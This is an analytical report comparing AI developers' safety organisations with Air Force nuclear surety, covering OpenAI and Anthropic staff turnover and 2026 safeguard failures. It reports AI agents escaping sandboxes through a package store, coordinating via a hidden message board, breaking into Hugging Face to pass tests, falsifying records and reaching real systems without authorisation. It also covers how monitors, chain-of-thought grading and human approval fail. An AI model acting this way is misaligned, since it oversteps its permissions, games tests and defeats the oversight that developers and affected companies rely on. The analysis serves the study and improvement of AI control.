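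OpenAI seems not to have kept its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team, even in the first year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised amount. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI published no figures, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The 2014 reviewers of the Air Force would have called this a "say-do gap".

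Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than eleven months after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). According to Engadget, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals, and said that this change had begun weeks earlier.

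### Where the work went

According to Techyes, John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over Leike's responsibilities. He had considerable standing in the company, but he inherited no separate team, and OpenAI does not appear to have renewed the computing promise. By late August he had left as well.

Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left. A former employee who had quit that April told the magazine that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as any person, and that only about 16 remained. This is one person's estimate, and he had left before most of the departures he was counting. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own figure.

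A smaller team, AGI Readiness, advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for such systems. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and the team broke up. Fortune (2024) described him as one of several people who had run into trouble at OpenAI over research they wanted to publish. Brundage said part of the team's work would go to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. He did not say where the rest of the staff would go, so outsiders could not tell who, if anyone, would advise on readiness.

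In September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced another team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which is very different from research on controlling such a system. Gizmodo treated the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which probably overstates its role. If Superalignment had a successor, it was the alignment researchers spread through the rest of the company.

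### The heads of Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. The team's work is closer to nuclear surety than Superalignment's was, because it is largely testing each new model and deciding whether the precautions are good enough. The team has often changed leaders.

| Head of Preparedness | In post | Next job |
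|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | AI reasoning, with safety as a related part |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | Intern on a team applying AI to healthcare |
| No full-time head known | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Implications of AI systems that improve themselves |

Candela seems to have chosen his unusual next step himself, announcing that he wanted to get back to building things after years as a manager. Testing continued while the post was empty because Johannes Heidecke, the head of a larger group, Safety Systems, was responsible for preparedness evaluations, TNW reported. But he also had to oversee model alignment and other work.

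In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head, and on 3 February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do and not much time. He held the post for less than six months.

No head of Preparedness stayed a full year, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for eight. Eight years may be too long for an AI developer, which changes much faster than a navy, but someone who leaves after eight months has barely had time to see how one generation of safeguards performs. The next head then has to learn which tests still work and which ones people run only out of habit.

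### The reorganisation of summer 2026

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. According to Wong, in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, Glaese was already a vice-president of research and head of alignment, and took charge of both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. According to TNW, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

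In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Only weeks earlier, during a test, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026), which relays the newspaper's account, attributes the change to streamlining. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks.

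On 18 August OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts agree about who does the work, and differ mainly over whether those people still make up a team.

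If OpenAI's account is right, one person is responsible for all the catastrophic risks, and she works on safety full time. That is a much better arrangement than the Air Force had in 2007. Her authority is less clear. She reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, and OpenAI has not said whether she can hold back a model over that executive's objection, or what share of staff and computing power she controls.

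### Making safety everyone's job

Chen publicly defended bringing safety closer to the development of models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. There is a good case for this, since a central safety team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers who built it. TNW pointed out that plenty of security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. It also noted that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, after the reorganisation, because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Somebody could therefore still slow development, although OpenAI had not said who made that decision.

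In 1992 the Air Force had similar reasons to believe that one command could run every kind of combat aircraft, and nobody there decided to neglect nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's version of the idea is better in one respect, because OpenAI is placing its safety staff beside the people who know the models best, whereas the Air Force gave its bombers to a command whose expertise was in fighters. But the decline after 1992 came from inattention as much as from a lack of expertise, and B-52 crews who knew their aircraft very well still stopped checking what was under the wings. A research team's main job is to make models more capable, and a product team's is to release them. When a deadline is close, a safety specialist inside such a team has to argue with the manager who decides their next promotion.

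Dividing the work by subject has another drawback, because some dangers belong to several subjects. An agent that breaks out of a test by hacking is a problem for the cyber specialists, the alignment researchers and whoever maintains the test computers. Each group could reasonably expect one of the others to deal with it.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows that safety staff and schedule managers can share a boss, as long as the safety staff have the power to stop the process. If OpenAI's safety specialists had that power, it would matter much less whether they sat in one team or five.

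### The board's committee

The formal power to stop a release at OpenAI lies above its safety teams. In May 2024, eleven days after Leike's public criticism, the board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Below the committee, staff on the Safety Advisory Group review test results and advise the company's leaders.

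The power to delay a model gives the committee more authority on paper than Superalignment had, since a research team could object to a launch but not prevent it. But the committee's members are outside directors who have other careers and depend on staff for information. Like almost any board committee, it therefore does not meet the test of having a senior person who works only on safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published an example of the committee delaying a model against management's wishes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever done so.

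### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives the job to one named person. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, this officer approved decisions to train or release models based on test results, had to make sure safety work had enough resources, and received any staff reports that the company was breaking its own rules. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

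Kaplan had the rank that the Defense Science Board wanted, and he could presumably get a broken test fixed with one message. But his other large job involved building the models whose risks he was supposed to judge, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had criticised a similar arrangement at NASA. Anthropic partly addressed his divided attention by advertising for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work.

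Google DeepMind relies on committees. In 2025 the company described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and Helen King, and a separate AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist. Its February 2025 safety framework left approval of plans for dealing with dangerous models to "appropriate" governance bodies, and listed these two councils and a third body at Google as examples. Committees can include people from many parts of a company, but the framework's wording does not specify which of the three must approve a plan. Many senior people in the Air Force shared responsibility for nuclear weapons in a similar way in 2007.

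Outsiders know little about how much power any of these people or bodies have in practice. Neither company appears to have published a case in which its officer or councils refused a release that the business wanted. Such a case would be better evidence of their power than the wording of either policy. Its absence is only weak evidence that they lack power, because a company may settle these disputes privately, or its developers may hold back models they expect reviewers to reject.

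### Pay, departures and computing power

OpenAI advertised base pay of up to $555,000 a year for a head of Preparedness, according to Tang, in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. The nuclear Air Force never showed so plainly how much it valued a job. But this is only one advertised salary, and OpenAI does not appear to publish what the staff who run the tests earn or how their pay compares with that of colleagues who train models.

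The evidence on whether OpenAI promotes safety staff is mixed. None of the three heads of Preparedness moved up to a larger safety job. But Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and was running Safety Systems three years later, and Glaese rose from head of alignment to an executive post that also covered research. Their careers suggest that a safety researcher can do well at OpenAI. They do not show whether the two were promoted for their safety work or their research, and there are too few cases for a firm conclusion.

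Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July 2026, and Achiam and Heidecke announced their departures the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics and reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, had left by mid-August after less than a year, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reported. But Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. One person told Axios that people saw the wider departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Without turnover figures for both safety staff and other employees, it is impossible to say whether safety staff leave OpenAI faster.

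In early 2026 OpenAI's internal projects were struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. That August Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but he gave no number. The only figure OpenAI seems ever to have attached to safety is the 20% of computing power it promised in 2023.

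### Prestige and upkeep

AI safety has higher standing than nuclear work had in the Air Force. Co-founders of the leading companies have run it, rivals poach each other's specialists, and a researcher with a good idea can become well known for it. This status is clearest for research that produces new ideas. Safeguards also need people to read the alerts, investigate incidents, replace tests that models have learned to recognise, and check that filters still cover every agent. A researcher would find it harder to publish a paper on keeping an existing monitor running for another year than on a new way to monitor a model.

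OpenAI has given this kind of work more attention since the incidents of 2026. Besides the computing power that Altman mentioned, the company's newsroom page, *Safety*, lists posts on how it detects misaligned models (29 October 2026) and on Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads (9 November). The Air Force also made its nuclear mission a priority after Minot, but the outside reviewers thought that this attention had soon waned. Whether OpenAI's attention lasts will depend partly on whether the people who run these systems in two or three years can build careers on this work.

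In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which may discourage others on its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI accused the three of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation, according to Kommersant's Russian news report *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. They deny breaking the rules. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies while it went on.

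Their account is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But if colleagues believe they could lose their jobs for handling an incident because nobody has settled the rules, the most capable will prefer other work. The missile officers at Malmstrom had likewise learned that they could advance their careers by spending less time on alert.

The letter also gives a small example of poor upkeep in one of a company's most routine safeguards, withdrawing access that people no longer need. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. By her account, the IT staff did not remove it, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

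David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned soon after the firings. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken" and one of "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also wanted them to hire people who had worked in such places.

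## AI safeguards found not to be working in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that several of the layers of protection they were already counting on did not work.

A safeguard can fail in three ways that look alike from outside. It may have decayed because people gradually stopped operating it properly, as the crews at Minot did. It may never have worked, because someone set it up wrongly or left it switched off and nobody checked. Or it may have worked on last year's models, but newer models may be able to get past it. Each needs a different repair. Retraining staff may fix decay, but it won't fix a filter that nobody connected, and restoring a safeguard to its original state won't help if newer models can get past it.

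### The package store at OpenAI

When OpenAI tests how well a model can hack, it switches off the filters that normally block such work, because they would hide the model's real ability. It then relies on containment to protect the outside world. In the tests of summer 2026, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. Some tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI let the agents request it from an internal store, which ran on a commercial program called Artifactory. The store could reach the internet, which made it a possible way out of the sandbox.

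Agents found ways to make the store fetch things from outside for them. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study of the attack for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages through the store, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

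According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its staff saw signs of trouble three times beforehand:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the store to exchange messages, and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
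- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the store, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it within hours and closed the routes the agents had used.

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, an agent reached the internet through it again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as missing warnings and failing to act on them. That is fair for May and June, but on 5 July the staff acted quickly. They treated the problem as a fault in the store's software that they could patch, but the larger problem was that many agents were working together to get out. The leaders of incident response did not know then that the agents had a message board, although one team had seen it almost six weeks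 earlier and the on-call staff had linked the June alert to it. OpenAI has not said whether either group told the leaders.

The fixes that OpenAI announced suggest why. It promised to specify more precisely which teams must join the response when a model misbehaves, and to clarify who may pause the activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. These responsibilities were therefore probably unclear before. In June, nobody seems to have been responsible for working out what the signs seen by different teams meant together.

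OpenAI said it already had security tests, but it did not say when anyone had last tried to escape through the package store. Its programs for monitoring models' chains of thought had mainly covered the agents that staff used for coding, not those in training runs and tests. OpenAI estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and the people who received an alert on 27 June did not.

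Faulty test questions made things worse. The hacking test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Some of the 198 may be merely very hard, but checking for impossible tasks beforehand would have been little trouble compared with what followed.

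The evidence on OpenAI's organisation comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The report by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI set the dates they covered and could remove confidential information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stood by their conclusions. They firmly established how the agents behaved, but the only account of who should have stopped the agents is a fairly candid one from OpenAI, the organisation at fault.

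### Tests that Anthropic left to others

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The outside organisation running the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything. They had been told they had no internet access. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

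Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. Nobody routinely checked that the sandbox was sealed, and no monitor could step in if it was not. One organisation ran the computers and the other supplied a model with its protections turned down, so each may have assumed that the other had checked.

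Anthropic had spent the spring improving its monitoring of agents that its own staff used for coding. It wrote that this work had not covered tests, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find a few serious events. In a hypothetical case where three of a developer's test records contain a break-in and it reviews a random 5% of all the records, there is an 86% chance that it will review none of the three.

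The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a related incident on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. There was no barrier between the model and the internet, so none failed.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Failure | Began | Developer noticed | Made public |
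|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages through the package store | 12 May 2026 | One team by about 26 May; the leaders in charge of incidents after 6 July | August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents take control of the store | 26 June 2026 | 5 July | August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's models reach real systems from outside tests | April 2026 | After 23 July | 30 July 2026 |
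| Anthropic's weapons filters do not run on contractors' chats | May 2025 | By April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

An alarm about a different problem led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. On 19 July a monitor flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July, then confirmed that the two companies were probably looking at the same event.

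Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and published its findings a week later. Anthropic's incidents were therefore not hard to find, and they had gone unnoticed for about three months because nobody had searched. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might have gone unnoticed much longer.

The longest gap was in protection against biological weapons. Since May 2025 Anthropic had protected its most capable models with classifiers, programs that read a conversation and block help with making such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on chats with the company's contractors until April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but Anthropic had neither intended to exempt them nor noticed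 the gap. Its published judgement of the risk had relied partly on the classifiers, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, notes that Anthropic then revised that judgement for the past as well.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

A safeguard can also fail without letting anything escape. The rule that graders must not see a model's chain of thought during training protects the chain of thought's value as evidence.

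OpenAI research published in 2025 showed that when models are about to cheat on a task, they often state this plainly in their reasoning. Another model, even a weaker one, can read that reasoning and raise an alarm. During training, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt at a task (an episode), and the model being trained learns from those scores.

When a model fakes a result and a grader lowers its score because its reasoning admitted the plan, the model can score better next time either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. In OpenAI's experiments, models under enough of this pressure learned to leave out the admission and kept cheating. A developer that wants to rely on the chain of thought later must therefore hide it from the graders during training.

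Both OpenAI and Anthropic broke this rule by accident. Anthropic did so more than once:

| Model | Share of training exposed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not established | Anthropic had not settled whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end | Technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | A separate technical error |
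| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of episodes | Reported in August 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 1.5% of episodes | A grader could read the reasoning |

The 8% figure comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April with Mythos Preview. The error affected three areas of training: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic does not appear to have published the error's start and end dates, but it lasted through the training of at least three models, the earliest of which came out in February 2026. The figures for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reported that the company's target was below 0.1%. The two models' exposure was at least 27 times that threshold. Both came out after Anthropic overhauled its training software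 in April, though some of their training may have happened earlier.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an analysis of these errors, argues that someone could easily have caught the large one by reading 100 randomly chosen examples of exactly what the graders received. With the chain of thought exposed in 8% of examples, the chance that all 100 would have looked clean is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had a 78% chance of revealing OpenAI's exposure, but only a 1% chance of revealing the small error in Opus 4.6. A 95% chance of catching that error would have required reading about 30,000 examples. The analysis estimates that the check would take a few hours of one person's time, and that a process to catch faulty tasks fairly reliably before they were used in training would take a couple of weeks.

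It also proposes a better test: changing only the chain of thought in a finished episode and scoring the episode again. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the grader can see the reasoning. This tests whether the rule is working, much as a dummy warhead would have tested the checks at Minot, and a computer can do it thousands of times a day.

The analysis guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure all of them hid the reasoning, though it calls this wild speculation. Anthropic's later account partly fits this guess. The company wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (the tasks and the software that runs and scores them) faster than its systems could vet them. It traced the leaks to several faulty settings in software where messy code had built up. Anthropic has not said whether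 anyone was responsible for the rule.

OpenAI found its error differently. It had built a system that automatically detects when graders can see a model's reasoning, and ran it on past training runs as well as new ones. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reviewed OpenAI's findings before the company published them. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood said it hoped the system would stop the error from recurring.

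### Whether the exposure did harm

Showing a model's reasoning to the grader does harm only if the reasoning affected the scores. One reader of the analysis of Anthropic's errors argued that it did not, because a grader checking whether a spreadsheet is correct doesn't need the model's reasoning. Another replied that graders often also judge whether the model behaved as its developer wants, and that even a grader that scores only task completion would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat.

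OpenAI offered evidence that its own exposure of reasoning to a grader was harmless. The exposure made no easily measurable difference to the scores, and a general measure of how well a monitor could follow the model's reasoning stayed about the same through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a smaller relative, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and found no difference in that measure, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

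Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have caused. Its remaining worry was about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power for itself in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those. Since 1.5% of episodes were exposed, that would be 15 episodes in every million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently through an arithmetic mistake). Average scores and the general measure of monitoring would hardly change, but modern training runs are so large that even this tiny fraction might teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such signs at perhaps 3%.

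It also warned that a developer could follow this rule, hiding every chain of thought from every grader, and still end up with reasoning that does not reveal much. A model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning because its developer trained it on text from an earlier model that did so, or because training on its final answers also affects its reasoning.

These errors probably did little damage, but they matter because they recurred so often after a company knew about them. Anthropic did not rely heavily on the chain of thought when arguing that its models were safe, which partly excuses it, although it wrote that it worked hard to avoid exactly this mistake.

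### People who approve and dismiss

Many developers also rely on a person as the last check on an agent's riskier actions. A coding agent, for example, may ask for approval before it deletes files or installs software. But an agent can ask dozens of times a day, and people tire of reading requests that are almost always harmless, a problem engineers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests. This is not in itself evidence that they have stopped reading the requests, since most probably deserve approval. Suppose a user should refuse 70 of 1,000 requests, 69 for ordinary reasons, such as an edit in the wrong file, and one because it is dangerous. A careful user who refuses all 70 approves 93%, while a user who misses only the dangerous one approves 93.1%. No developer could tell these users apart from their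 approval rates. It would have to insert a harmless request that looks dangerous, as airports do with fake threat images to test screeners.

The rare-target experiments suggest that many people would miss it. Nobody appears to have published such a test on people who supervise AI agents, so it is unknown how well human approval works there, which is a reason not to count it as a strong safeguard.

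Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed some of the correct flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. On-call staff at OpenAI made a similar decision on 27 June, when they judged that something their software had detected did not matter and let a test continue.

People under this kind of load are not necessarily careless. If 99 of every 100 alerts are false, someone who dismisses everything is right 99% of the time, and a manager who looks only at accuracy will find nothing to correct. Reviewers also have limited time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, people at Anthropic examined about 50 cases a week by hand when monitoring the company's internal agents. The agents at OpenAI posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each,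 one person would need 194 hours, nearly five working weeks, to read them once. Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of their reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Both companies have moved towards letting software approve actions. OpenAI's coding product has a mode called auto-review, in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user. When OpenAI applied it to records from the Hugging Face attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Those results are preliminary and come from an attack OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI's report doesn't give the false alarm rate, which affects whether users will keep the mode on. The agents in the attack were not running under auto-review, because OpenAI used it in its products but not in its research.

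A reviewing model does not get bored, but it may miss the same problems as the model it reviews, much as the four crews at Minot shared one false belief. Its reviews also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated, though OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had seen altered the logs its own monitors used.

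### Sorting the failures

The clearest example of a safeguard that never worked is the filters for contractors' chats, which Anthropic had never applied to those chats. The isolation of its outside tests also never worked, at least in the tests that went wrong. The tester had set up the connection wrongly from the start, so the failure was not due to anyone becoming less careful. In both cases, a single attempt to get past the safeguard on its first day would have exposed the problem.

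OpenAI's package store looks more like a barrier that models had become capable enough to get past. Agents escaped through flaws in its software that the manufacturer did not know about, and weaker models would probably not have found them. But greater capability explains only part of the failure. OpenAI had given agents in separate sandboxes the same password to the store, which let them use it as a message board without exploiting any flaw. A competent human tester could have noticed that years earlier. There is also no published evidence of how well the store contained older models, which may not have tried to escape through it.

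Decay in the strict sense, where people keep up a practice but do it less well than before, is harder to find. The best candidate is Anthropic's review of training environments. The company had been building tools to catch cheating in training since early 2025. A year later, it reported that the system was under strain, with reviewers wrongly clearing environments and a growing backlog of faults. The reviews got worse because the workload rose, as in Repenning and Sterman's model, where extra production crowds out maintenance. The Air Force's checks took more than a decade to reach the same condition.

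The decision of 27 June does not fit any of these descriptions well. The alarm worked, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff had ever responded better to such alarms. They had probably never practised responding to agents that cooperate. The Air Force also lacked practice after it stopped rehearsing its whole nuclear mission, but its crews had once known how to do it.

### The repairs

Anthropic's largest repairs began before its incidents came to light. In April 2026 it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from rewarding cheating to broken tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and required each team to meet certain conditions before returning to its old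 work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

Much of this special effort had therefore ended before anyone discovered that models had been reaching real systems since April. A temporary surge can fix the problems on its list, but this one's list did not include outside tests.

After July, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests on unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each task can be solved. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand.

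The request that testers let the model attack its own sandbox is probably the most useful of these, because it tests the sandbox against the model it has to contain. Repeating the exercise for each new model would reveal a sandbox that could no longer contain the model before a real test did. Testing only part of a safeguard gives weaker assurance. Three days after publishing its April risk update, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

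OpenAI stopped the internal model behind most of the attack and locked its files away. It removed the package store from its research environment, cut other routes to the internet, and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt would be enough reason to pause. But the rule will not help if staff wrongly feel sure that an alert is false, and in June they had an innocent-sounding explanation, that the activity came from a hacking test.

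OpenAI's list of "Changes made" included two systems it was still developing, one to find and stop any test across the company and another to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert. Control Room, which OpenAI described on 9 November, appears to do at least the first. The company does not appear to have published how often the 30-minute rule has led to a pause, or the result of any drill.

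In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately broken hacking task with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or looks for a solution elsewhere. Someone will have to replace the task whenever models learn to recognise it.

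## Safety policies, outside grades and audits of AI developers

OpenAI found the attack on Hugging Face through an alarm about something else, and Anthropic searched for its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. AI developers are usually judged by their published safety policies, grades from outsiders, tests of their models and, increasingly, audits, but none of these led to either discovery. The Air Force relied on similar measures, and its units passed every surety inspection in the year of the Minot flight.

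### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model crossed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet say what models several generations away would need. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

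When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it reported several lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to provisional tests. In some tests it might have missed basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The disclosure is a good sign, since the checks crews skipped at Minot left no record. But the first two lapses are the kind anyone could find by comparing the paperwork with the policy.

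In February 2026 Anthropic cited its level 3 protections as proof that the policy had worked. At the time, its filters against biological weapons were still not running on contractors' chats, a more serious lapse that the policy's strict wording did not reveal.

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

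Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could build some of the higher-level safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining level 4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

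Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces hard commitments with a published list of goals, and the company will grade its own progress on them. Anthropic will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts appointed by Anthropic must review the report.

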